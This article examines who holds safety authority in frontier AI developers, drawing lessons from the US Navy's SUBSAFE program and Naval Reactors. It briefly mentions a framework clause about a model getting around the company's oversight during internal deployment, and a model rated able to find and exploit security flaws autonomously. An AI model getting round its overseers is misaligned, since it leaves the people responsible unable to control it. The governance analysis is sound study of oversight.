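# Centralized and embedded safety authority in organizations building advanced AI

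## What safety authority is and where it can sit

Safety authority is the recognized power, inside an organization that makes something dangerous, to set safety requirements, grant exceptions to them, check that people have followed them, or approve or refuse the product's use. Navies, oil companies, nuclear operators and space agencies have all had to decide who holds it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same decision, which in practice means choosing who can stop a model's release and who can overrule that person.

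You can rarely tell from a job title who holds safety authority. A head of safety may have the final say on a launch, or may only give advice that the launch manager is free to ignore. Suppose a company has trained a model that writes and runs software, and has announced a release date. The company requires the model to refuse at least 99 of every 100 requests for help breaking into a computer network. Nine days before the release date, an evaluator tries a new way of phrasing these requests, and the model refuses only 94 of every 100. Retraining it would take three weeks.

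### Four powers

Four separate powers affect what happens next, although people often speak of them as one. Someone set the requirement at 99 rather than, say, 90. Someone may be able to grant a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement, and so allow the model's release to a few hundred vetted customers while retraining continues. Someone verifies compliance by rerunning the tests and confirming that the evaluator used the version that will ship; when people outside the work do this, it is a compliance audit. Someone may also have to certify the model, which means formally deciding, on that evidence, that it meets its requirements and may go into use.

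Safety authority includes the power to grant waivers, which is easy to overlook. Anyone who can waive a requirement freely can undo it without rewriting it, so a safety office that writes strict rules has little control over what ships if product managers grant the exceptions. NASA limits this power. Under its *NPR 8715.3E*, every requirement holds unless someone formally grants relief, and the agency cannot grant relief from outside requirements such as federal regulations. NASA's governance handbook (2023) also requires the organization at the level that set a requirement to approve any departure from it, unless it has formally delegated that approval. Managers one level up are told of the request and may overrule the decision.

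Technical authority belongs to the person or office that owns the technical requirements and alone may approve departures from them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a US space shuttle, recommended that NASA establish an independent body with this authority. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo explain in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* that the board also wanted the body to verify launch readiness for itself and to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board drew on the US Navy's submarine and reactor programs, which keep technical authority separate from program management, which is responsible for a product's cost, schedule and performance.

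Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, gives a similar list of everyday decisions that a safety group should take part in: ownership of technical standards, waivers and readiness reviews. Woods adds the definition of anomalies. In the invented company, this would mean deciding whether a drop to 94 under unusual phrasing breaks the requirement or is an oddity of the test. A manager with the power to call it an oddity may never need to ask for a waiver.

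### Three places to put them

With embedded authority, the safety staff belong to the building team and answer to its managers. The evaluator sits a few desks from the engineers who trained the model, which is partly why the evaluator thought of the new phrasing. The launch manager, who is also responsible for the release date and writes the evaluator's performance review, hears the result within the hour. That manager may well delay the release, but may also decide that six failures in a hundred are tolerable with an extra filter in front of the model. In that case, nobody outside the team has to be told the failure rate.

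Centralized authority belongs to a body outside the building teams, with its own reporting line. Suppose the evaluators work in a safety office whose head reports to the chief executive. The product team hands over the finished model, and the office runs its own tests. If the model refuses too few of the requests it should refuse, the head of the office blocks the release, and the launch manager has to appeal to the chief executive. The office's evaluators are under less pressure to meet the release date than evaluators on the product team would be. But they receive the model late, have two other releases waiting, and have not spent months watching this model work, so they may never think to test a phrasing that gets past its refusals.

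A matrix arrangement puts safety staff inside the teams building the AI, while a central safety body pays, promotes and directs them. The evaluator again works among the engineers and finds the problem just as early, but now reports it to both the head of safety and the launch manager. The launch manager's opinion no longer decides the evaluator's promotion. If the head of safety and the launch manager disagree, the dispute goes to whoever oversees both.

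Monteiro and colleagues use "matrix" more loosely, for any structure in which a unit's safety manager answers to two bosses, and they find that the two rarely have equal influence. Usually one boss chooses the person for the job, sets the goals and rates the performance, and the other boss loses influence. They call the result an "asymmetrical matrix". If the business unit has more influence, the central experts become advisers whom the unit consults when it wants an opinion. If the center has more influence, and the central body has authority to intervene, safety staff take part in the decision itself. The invented company could therefore turn its matrix into an embedded arrangement just by letting the launch manager write the evaluator's review.

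Monteiro and colleagues argue that decentralized safety structures undermine the prevention of major accidents. They support this with earlier accident inquiries and with their own fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at one oil and gas company, which they chose because its safety function was highly decentralized. Such fieldwork can show how a poor decision gets through, but not how much better a centralized company would have done in the same position. The researchers accept that decentralized designs may produce safe outcomes, but they expect that sooner or later a manager in some unit, facing a choice between production and safety, will decide with too little rigor. They also say that centralization sends decisions up to senior managers, who become overloaded and slow to respond.

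Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, doubts that independence alone is enough. Woods argues that a safety organization should be independent, involved, informed and informative, but stresses that these requirements conflict. A group that has influence with senior managers can lose contact with operations. Managers who see its questions as a threat can exclude it from real decisions and keep it busy with irrelevant statistics. A group that works closely with operational staff stays in contact but needs some protection before it can tell senior managers what they would rather not hear.

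Woods is also skeptical of a single command center, and cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Ostrom found that command from above worked poorly and that several overlapping authorities could manage a resource well. Woods's analogy has limits, because fishers can see their catch shrinking, whereas managers under production pressure, as Woods points out, find it very hard to see a safety margin eroding.

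### Advice, veto and certification

Where safety staff sit in an organization does not determine how much authority they have. An adviser has to persuade the decision-makers, a veto holder can block a decision by objecting, and a certifier has to approve a decision before it takes effect.

The difference is clearest when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the invented company has finished only half of its tests on launch morning. An adviser can urge delay, but the launch manager can go ahead anyway. A veto holder can stop the launch, but has to act on half the evidence and face colleagues who will ask exactly what is wrong. If the veto holder hesitates, the model ships. If the release needs a certifier's signature, the model isn't released until the tests are complete, so the people who want to launch have to produce the evidence.

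OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, provides for advice at the working level. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. NASA's rules are closer to certification. The relevant technical authorities must formally agree that a technical or operational risk to safety or mission success is acceptable before the responsible manager can formally accept it. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their spokesperson, must also agree. The manager remains responsible for the outcome even after the technical authorities have agreed.

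The strength of a veto depends on who may overrule it. If a launch manager could set aside a safety officer's refusal with an email, the officer would in practice be an adviser. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain what happens when a program asks for relief from a technical authority's requirement and disagrees with the answer. The answer binds the program, so its managers cannot proceed regardless. They can accept it, withdraw the request, or ask for a review at a higher level, where senior people from both the technical and the program side hear the dispute.

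### Four questions

Organizations with similar charts can differ greatly in who can say no, who can overrule that person, who controls the safety staff's pay and careers, and who sees the evidence first.

Any account of who can say no should name a particular person or office and the particular decision they can refuse. A general right to raise concerns is weaker than this power. NASA staff, for example, may file a formal dissent and take it up to the Administrator, who heads the agency. This entitles them to a review by higher managers, which is valuable, but others hold the power to refuse.

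It also matters what an override requires of the person who makes it. At NASA, an authority who overrules a lower-level decision has to explain the override to the person who raised the issue and to those higher in the chain. A chief executive who must give reasons to a board will probably overrule less casually than one who can settle the matter in an informal conversation.

Even people with strong principles care about their pay and careers. Monteiro and colleagues point out that employees also want approval and recognition for their contributions, which a boss controls too. NASA appoints and funds its technical authorities separately from the programs they oversee. Woods likewise recommends that safety organizations have separate funding and leaders chosen from outside the normal chain of command, but admits that this is an awkward request because senior managers would have to fund a group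 whose job is to question their decisions.

Whoever sees the evidence first can decide whether to repeat a test, how to describe the result and whom to tell. Amazon's published policy for its frontier models is unusually specific about who must be told. The team that runs the evaluations reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The executive in charge of building the model is therefore among the first to know. Senior leadership then reviews the evaluation of the safeguards when deciding whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 10% on whether it designates people to advise and challenge management on risk, having found no clear mention of such a role. The score reflects what Amazon has published, and its internal practice could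 be better or worse.

### The decisions in an AI model's life

AI developers have to attach these powers to particular decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. At these stages, any developer must decide whether to begin or continue training, whether to let its own staff and systems use the model, and whether to release it to the public.

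OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that sets out reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. They give a certifier something definite to accept or reject. The invented company's product team, for instance, would have to argue in writing why a model that refuses 94 requests in 100 is safe enough for these customers behind this filter. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new and complex behavior emerges at each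 level of capability, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes so fast.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases, and some researchers suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and the company records a justification informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The framework does not name the approver at that point, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more on deployment decisions. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around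 the company's oversight.

Companies are still rearranging who reports to whom. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a dispute over whether it had also disbanded its preparedness team. Meanwhile, models have become dangerous enough that the power to refuse on safety grounds needs to begin before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. At the lower threshold, High, OpenAI's policy withholds deployment until safeguards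 have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

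## SUBSAFE: how the US Navy certifies submarines as safe to dive

SUBSAFE is the US Navy's program for certifying that a submarine can keep the sea out and can return to the surface if water gets in. The Navy created it on June 3, 1963, fifty-four days after the submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard. It is a standard example of centralized safety authority because people outside the building program own the safety requirements and check compliance with them. It also relies heavily on checks inside the shipyards.

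### The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On April 10, 1963, soon after a long stay in the shipyard, it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off New England. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians.

Nobody knows the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). In that account, a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop it. Spray shorted the electrical system, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze inside the piping and restricted the flow.

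Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. (Brazing joins pipes with a melted filler metal, without melting the pipes.) During the submarine's last shipyard period, inspectors tested 145 of these joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, on what the Navy called a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning the tests were not to hold up the ship. They found about 20 joints, or 14%, substandard. If the other joints were as bad, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. Even if the inspectors chose the 145 at random, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 600.

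The Navy let the ship sail anyway. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators looked into what could have justified this decision. They also found that records for some of the submarine's work and materials were incomplete or missing, so the Navy could not establish afterward which parts were sound. SUBSAFE's founders tried to fix both problems by giving people who weren't responsible for the schedule the power to stop a ship, and by requiring signed records before a ship could go to sea.

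### Three independent offices

SUBSAFE belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. According to the DoW Inspector General (2026), the US military's internal watchdog, NAVSEA's commander is responsible for the program. Below the commander, three organizationally independent offices divide the work. People in the program call this arrangement the separation of powers or, less formally, the three-legged stool.

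The technical authority sits in NAVSEA's ship design and engineering directorate. Its experts hold formal warrants, each for a defined technical area. A warrant holder sets the standards in that area, decides whether to waive them for a part that falls short, and is accountable for the decision. Warrant holders must identify the risk before they approve a waiver, and they treat waivers as exceptions. They do not run the building program or certify submarines.

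Program managers are accountable for meeting the SUBSAFE requirements as well as their budgets and deadlines, but they cannot change the requirements. According to Leveson, they may choose only among design options that the technical authority has already found acceptable. A NASA team that studied the program for several months (2002) reported that managers must formally request the technical authority's approval to waive or adapt a requirement. The team described safety requirements as "virtually outside the trade-space", meaning that managers could not give up safety for a lower price or an earlier delivery.

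The submarine safety and quality assurance office administers the program and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work. Its engineers can challenge the other two offices on compliance and halt a certification. They do not control the technical standards, so they cannot excuse a substandard part on their own.

NASA found that program managers for new submarines reported through the Program Executive Officer for Submarines to a civilian assistant secretary in charge of acquisition, while the safety office reported through NAVSEA to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The separation was weaker for submarines already in service, because their program managers and the safety office reported to the same deputy commander. In 2002 that deputy commander, Rear Admiral Phil Davis, was also the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, so he oversaw both the program managers, who had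 deadlines to meet, and the safety office that audited them. The NASA team still judged that the safety office kept its independence. The technical authority was in a different directorate under a different admiral.

Every shipyard or other facility that does SUBSAFE work also has a local SUBSAFE director, who checks compliance on site and answers to the safety office for it. NAVSEA has also delegated some technical decisions to certain field offices, which can accept small departures from the requirements within written limits. It did so partly because headquarters was shrinking.

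Staffing is a weakness of central technical authority, because engineers at headquarters need to know enough to refuse a bad proposal and explain why. By 1998 NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year. It then hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy might soon struggle to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

### What the certificate covers

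A SUBSAFE certificate covers watertight integrity and the ability to recover from flooding. It does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor, which has its own organization. Each class of submarine has "boundary books", in which engineers list the structures, systems and components that matter for flooding and recovery. A worker can look up whether a particular valve is inside the boundary.

Leveson thinks SUBSAFE's narrow scope helps explain why people accept the program, since the extra rigor applies only where a mistake could stop a submarine from surfacing. The Navy can also relax other rules without changing SUBSAFE's. When it recently made 3D-printed parts easier to use, it kept its quality requirements for SUBSAFE systems and added tracking and inspection, according to Seapower's *Navy Removes Bureaucratic Barriers to Accelerate 3D Printing and Accelerate Submarine Lethality*.

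The 2005 collision of USS San Francisco shows how much the certificate covers. The submarine ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member and injuring others. SUBSAFE's staff count the outcome as a success because the pressure hull held, the emergency blow system worked and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

New technology forces the Navy to reconsider where to draw the boundary. The Virginia class was its first to steer and dive mainly by computer. A NAVSEA team wrote ten rules for the critical functions, with an overarching rule that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. Gary Dunlap, the class's former technical director, recalls in Bob Schultz and Janey Nodeen's collection *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* that three people then wrote a new certification manual for the system. They copied the format and approach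 of the SUBSAFE manual, and the first ship was already on its way to certification as they worked.

### From contract to unrestricted operations

A new submarine takes about five years to build, and certification begins with the contract. NAVSEA writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the contract, specifying both how the shipbuilder must do the critical work and what the result must be.

For a weld in a seawater pipe, the shipyard buys metal to a set specification, and inspectors check it on arrival and track it in storage. The yard uses a qualified welding procedure, and the welder has trained and qualified in that procedure. When the weld is finished, the welder signs a record of the work. Someone then tests the weld with calibrated instruments and records the result.

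The Navy calls these papers objective quality evidence. By NASA's description, it can be any factual statement about how good a product or service is, in numbers or words, as long as it rests on something that others can verify, such as a measurement, a test or an observation. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work without such evidence, no matter how skilled the worker or how good the result. An excellent weld therefore fails if its record is missing. The Navy also does not accept a calculated probability that the pipe will hold as a substitute for the record. Leveson explains that such estimates usually cannot be verified.

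Reviewers independent of the work check the evidence, and the yard keeps it for the life of the submarine. A Navy supervising office at each contractor monitors the work day to day. Both the contractor and that office must formally state that the work complies.

The supervising office audits large sections of the hull as they are finished. The safety office at headquarters may send its own auditors for a first look at the pressure hull, valves and piping, and it sends them for a final audit shortly before the crew takes over. They write each deficiency on a card. NAVSEA must accept the answers to some cards before the crew can begin its "fast cruise", a full rehearsal beside the pier with no outside contact. The other cards can wait.

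The program manager uses a formal checklist to assemble the certification package, which the technical authority and the safety office must both review and approve. The manager then presents it to the certifying official, with representatives of both offices in the room, and attests that the submarine's condition is satisfactory. For a new submarine, this official is the Program Executive Officer for Submarines. Any participant can stop the process until everyone is satisfied that an issue has been resolved. Before signing, the official must discuss and resolve any dissent and confirm that everyone agrees.

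Robert Frick, the first holder of that post to certify a newly built submarine, describes in *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* how this worked under pressure. The Secretary of the Navy threatened to fire Frick and others because the commissioning of USS Seawolf might be delayed. Frick told him in person that Seawolf would not go to sea until they could assure everyone's safety. At the certification meeting, nearly everyone said the ship was ready. Frick then asked the safety office's representative, who said no despite the others' stares.

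This is one participant's memory, and Frick does not explain what was wrong with the ship or how long the delay lasted. The official who received the refusal had also already resisted the Secretary. A safety office with the same formal position would have found it harder to keep refusing if the certifying official had been more willing to give in to pressure.

Certification at this point allows only sea trials. The crew takes the submarine through its operating range in small steps over several trips, with a period in dry dock before the last trip. NAVSEA then conducts a second review before it authorizes unrestricted operations. The crew's rehearsal, the trials and the final work usually take about three months.

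### Keeping the certificate valid

Repairs can invalidate a submarine's certification, since replacing a seawater valve, for example, opens a system that auditors have approved. The Navy uses re-entry control to manage any work that could change a certified part of the boundary. Before the job starts, someone authorizes it in writing and specifies the work and the standard it must meet. The people who authorize, perform and certify the job all sign for it. An independent reviewer checks that the papers are complete, and the yard tests the system before closing the record. The procedure applies from construction onward, once a component has had its first pre-test inspection.

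Parts also wear out when nobody touches them, which the original program did not handle well. In 1969 the Navy considered running USS Queenfish for an extra year before its overhaul and inspected the submarine to see whether that would be safe. In *SUBSAFE* (2006), Jim Lloyd, then a senior safety official at NASA, called the results "surprisingly poor". The Navy responded with a schedule of periodic inspections and tests for critical items. It can now forbid a submarine to submerge if an inspection or test is overdue, unless NAVSEA grants a waiver.

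An overhaul of more than six months ends much as construction does, with a headquarters audit and a certification meeting. For shorter jobs, the shipyard's own quality staff and the fleet audit the work. Headquarters later checks the yard's methods but does not inspect each submarine.

### Auditing ships, shipyards and headquarters

The Navy runs two kinds of compliance audit. In a certification audit, the auditors examine a single submarine. They sample the evidence behind the work, inspect some installed equipment and trace a few critical components, such as an emergency blow valve, through all their records. In a functional audit, they examine an organization, such as a shipyard, a contractor or an engineering office. They read its procedures and watch its people work to judge whether it can reliably produce parts that deserve certification.

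Every two years, staff from the shipyards and other field organizations can also audit NAVSEA headquarters, and headquarters managers have to correct any problems the staff find. This matters in a centralized system because an error in the central standards or in their interpretation can affect every submarine.

According to Leveson, a typical SUBSAFE audit team has twenty to thirty people, about 80% of whom come from other SUBSAFE facilities rather than headquarters. For example, DVIDS's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* reported that Norfolk Naval Shipyard's auditors supported 17 certification audits and 15 functional audits during one period around the COVID pandemic. A shipyard engineer who audits another yard knows where people tend to cut corners and takes home useful ideas.

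The auditors begin by assuming that the facility complies, then try to confirm it. They must tie each finding to a clear violation of a requirement or label it an operational improvement. They aim to make submarines safer and avoid blaming individuals. NASA found that Portsmouth Naval Shipyard similarly did not punish honest errors but could discipline workers who failed to report them. This makes it easier for honest people to admit errors, though it offers less protection against someone who deliberately records a false number.

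### The record since 1963

Sullivan told Congress that 16 American submarines sank from causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. The only one to sink since SUBSAFE began was USS Scorpion, in May 1968, with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and no certified submarine has been lost.

The old loss rate is a poor guide to what would have happened without SUBSAFE. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 16 more submarines between 1963 and 2010, the last year on Leveson's chart of losses. It actually lost one. However, on Lloyd's list, 13 of the 16 losses through 1963 came in or before 1944. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost only three submarines: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher in 1963. At one loss every six years, it would have lost about eight more by 2010.

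Eight is still far more than one, but a rate based on three losses is very uncertain. If nothing changed in 1963 and the four losses since 1945 fell at random across the 65 years to 2010, three or more would fall in the first 18 years about 7% of the time. Thresher should arguably be left out, because the Navy started the program in response to that loss, and ending the earlier period just after a disaster tends to inflate its loss rate. Without Thresher, a pattern at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 19% of the time. A better comparison would count losses per submarine per year at sea, because the fleet's size and operations also changed.

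The engineering changed along with the organization. *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, written by veterans, describes larger emergency blow pipes that did not freeze, hull valves that the crew could close remotely, spray guards around reactor controls and a way to use leftover steam for a few minutes of propulsion after a reactor shutdown. When Electric Boat, a private shipbuilder, X-rayed the brazed joints on USS Lincoln, many failed and had to be replaced. The overhaul of USS Plunger took 25 months. These changes would have saved lives even if program managers had kept all their old powers, but the managers might then have postponed some of the changes.

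Leveson writes that in 1967, under Cold War pressure to keep submarines available, the Chief of Naval Operations approved a shortened overhaul for Scorpion and deferred its required SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion did not get the new emergency blow system or the central valve controls. SUBSAFE's stricter standards had added to the pressure by making some parts scarce. Leveson thinks Scorpion was most likely lost because one of its own torpedoes exploded inside the boat, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

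If they are right, Scorpion's sinking is weak evidence about SUBSAFE's engineering but better evidence about who had authority over its requirements. Four years after the Navy issued those requirements, its most senior officer could set them aside for a particular submarine. A safety record that counts only certified submarines omits such decisions.

The research submarine USS Dolphin nearly sank in 2002. It was charging its batteries on the surface in rough seas when water came in through the main hatch area, causing flooding and fires that the crew could not stop. All 43 people aboard abandoned ship and survived. Sullivan, who contributed an account to *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, estimates that the boat was about two minutes from losing buoyancy. Alterations over more than 35 years had weakened the boat's unusual safety features, while a research office and the Pacific submarine force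 shared responsibility for it. The Navy afterward redrew Dolphin's SUBSAFE boundary to include the features that kept water out.

### Why Leveson thinks it works

Leveson calls the separation of powers the cornerstone of the program. Program managers face cost and schedule pressure every day, so it helps if they cannot choose unsafe options. The technical authority can make decisions without having to defend a delivery date, and the safety office can question both the program managers and the technical authority. The Navy also learned that the people who verify compliance need equal standing with the other two groups.

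But Leveson adds that the structure works only because top managers support it. When program managers complain that SUBSAFE will keep them from delivering on time, their superiors side with SUBSAFE. The separation of powers determines who can raise and maintain an objection, but senior officers still have to accept the delay.

Habits are much of the rest of the explanation. Headquarters staff retrain every year. They watch a video about Thresher and, according to Sullivan, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Facilities must report significant problems to headquarters within 24 hours. The program has written procedures, so it does not depend on one forceful leader. SUBSAFE's leaders name ignorance, arrogance and complacency as their greatest challenges. Leveson describes a "chronic uneasiness" among the staff that keeps them looking for problems.

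Leveson lists more than a dozen such factors and thinks private industry could adopt most of them, since private contractors already do much of the Navy's work. A single successful program cannot show which factors mattered most. Leveson also relied partly on information from people close to the program, including Al Ford, who was probably the one who said no to Frick about Seawolf. The evidence for separating the offices is stronger in particular decisions, such as the one about Seawolf, than in the program's whole record.

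### Complacency in the 1980s

The Navy had audited SUBSAFE work since 1963, but it did not set up the independent safety office in its present form until September 1985. That office therefore cannot be credited with the program's first 22 years without the loss of a certified submarine.

By then the program was in trouble. NAVSEA had ordered a full evaluation in 1984, and the new office's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary. Several components had also failed or caused incidents. The Navy's chief engineer appointed a senior group to investigate, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the work more urgent. According to Sullivan, the reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements.

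Until 1986, the auditors examined only individual ships. Leveson reports that the Navy decided these audits had not been thorough enough, and that people had come to assume a follow-up audit would find nothing. A ship audit could show that one submarine's paperwork was in order while the shipyard or headquarters was slowly becoming careless. In response, the Navy began regular audits of organizations.

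The Navy took longer to make sure that auditors saw all the relevant work. Jess Schrum, who took over the safety office in 1993, recalls in *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* that Electric Boat was sending some SUBSAFE work through different Navy contract offices to avoid oversight, audit and certification. In Schrum's account, NAVSEA responded in 1996 with a formal list of the organizations allowed to do SUBSAFE work. Another former head of the office remembered the list as a way to control repairs by the fleet. NAVSEA had gone more than thirty years without such a list.

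### Falsified tests and improper welds

The most serious known breach of the evidence system occurred at Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, the company's director of metallurgy, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what its foundry in Tacoma, Washington, cast for the Navy. The fraud lasted 32 years and affected 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Thomas was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

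Neither the Navy's nor the shipbuilders' checks had exposed the fraud before a lab employee noticed altered test cards in 2017. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers knew of it before then. Bradken reported the discrepancies to the Navy but then made misleading statements suggesting that they did not involve fraud. The company admitted that this hindered the Navy's investigation (Department of Justice, *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*, 2020).

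Auditors who work from records can find a missing signature or two documents that disagree, but they are much less likely to catch false test results that are consistent with each other. In this case, the person producing the results worked for the company selling the steel. To catch that kind of fraud, someone independent has to retest the metal or compare the reported results with the test machine's original readings. Bradken's settlement required controls of this sort, including a new laboratory data system designed to prevent fraud and staff dedicated to overseeing the tests.

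The Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the affected parts, and it kept the submarines in service while monitoring some of them. Certified submarines had been diving for decades with steel that did not meet the requirements. Generous design margins probably helped them survive, and those margins would have protected the crews regardless of who held safety authority.

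Welding has also caused repeated trouble. Fein reports in *Navy Report* that, after an earlier investigation of faulty pipe welds on Virginia-class submarines, the Navy concluded that a bad weld was unlikely to fail and would leak before it broke, giving the crew time to respond. In 2024 the owner of Newport News Shipbuilding admitted that some welders had "knowingly circumvented" procedures on military vessels, though it ruled out malicious intent. The Navy identified three affected ships and began examining welds on 23 more, according to Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024). The company initially estimated that fewer than two dozen welders were involved, according to Janes.

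The Newport News case may not have involved SUBSAFE work. The Secretary of the Navy told Congress that none of the questionable welds were on components that affect safety or operations, according to The Maritime Executive's *At Least One Carrier and Two Subs Affected*. But as in the Bradken case, the warning came from people close enough to the work to see what the records left out. Some shipbuilders reported themselves and others called the company's hotline, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *Faulty Welding Found on Newport News Shipbuilding Submarines, Aircraft Carriers*.

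## Naval Reactors: one office responsible for every reactor

Naval Reactors is the office in charge of every nuclear reactor in the US Navy, from design to disposal of the radioactive parts. SUBSAFE divides safety authority among three offices, but Naval Reactors puts the technical requirements, program managers and compliance audits under one director. At the end of 2025, that director was responsible for the reactors in 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three moored training ships, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026).

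### Rickover's two jobs

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, went to the atomic research site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 and left convinced that the Navy should build a nuclear submarine. Few people agreed. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, admirals had other priorities, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency for nuclear technology, doubted that such a submarine was feasible. Rickover drafted letters for the Navy's leaders to sign, won the support of General Electric and Westinghouse, and persisted until the commission gave in.

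He then took a post in both organizations. If either one refused him something, he could reply that it was a priority for the other. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, got under way less than eight years after the Navy formally asked for one. The double post began as a way around other people's refusals, and it later helped to protect the office's own refusals.

Rickover ran the program for 34 years and supervised it closely. Project officers at each laboratory and shipyard reported directly to him. Every night he took home the pink carbon copies of whatever his staff had typed, drafts included. When his officers protested that they could not keep track of so much paper, he told them to make sure he never knew more about their work than they did.

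### The director's protections in law

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, the day after Rickover retired, to preserve the arrangements Rickover had built. Because a later president could revoke the order, Congress wrote it into law in October 1984, so that only another law could change it (U.S. Code, 2012). When Congress later created a nuclear security agency inside the Department of Energy, it made the director a deputy administrator there and left the order's powers intact (U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*). Congress re-enacted that guarantee in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

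Suppose a new aircraft carrier is due to sail, but the director will not let its reactors start because some valve tests are incomplete. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) gives the director several protections against pressure from people who want the ship to sail.

One is the director's rank. A naval officer who becomes director is nominated for four-star admiral. In 2003 the office was part of the Naval Sea Systems Command, whose commander had three stars. The officers in charge of building carriers and submarines ranked lower still, so none of these officers could simply order the director to accept the valves.

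The director's term is eight years, twice the usual term of a Chief of Naval Operations. An impatient superior cannot expect a more accommodating successor within a few months. Unlike most officers, the director does not need a favorable report to get another assignment in two years.

The director of Naval Reactors can be dismissed before the end of the term only if the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy both agree. Robert Frick had no such protection when a Secretary of the Navy threatened to fire him over delays to USS Seawolf. To remove the director of Naval Reactors, the same Secretary would have needed the agreement of the Secretary of Energy, who was not responsible for delivering ships.

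The director also reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and may go to either Secretary, so nobody in between can weaken or withhold a warning. The order requires the director to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, which makes it harder to appoint a compliant outsider. It also gives the director a say in choosing the people who supervise, operate and maintain the reactors.

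These defenses have gaps. In 2015 Admiral John Richardson left the post after about three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, and a director who hopes for that promotion has a reason to please those who grant it. Politics can also interfere with the appointment. The Senate took about six months to confirm the current director, Admiral William Houston, while one senator blocked all military promotions over an unrelated policy, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. The order also offers no protection if it is the director who wants to start the reactors too soon.

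### How engineers approve a change

The fullest public account of the office's daily work is in the second volume of NASA's benchmarking exchange with the Navy (NASA, 2003). The NASA team relied largely on meetings with Naval Reactors staff, including a day and a half of classified discussions, and the office's head of reactor safety helped verify the description. The account is therefore a good guide to how the office intends to work, but a weaker guide to how closely people follow the rules.

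When engineers at one of the program's two design laboratories want to change the material in a valve, for example, they must write their recommendation without first finding out what headquarters would like to hear. If a colleague at the laboratory disagrees, the engineers include the objection and explain why they did not accept it.

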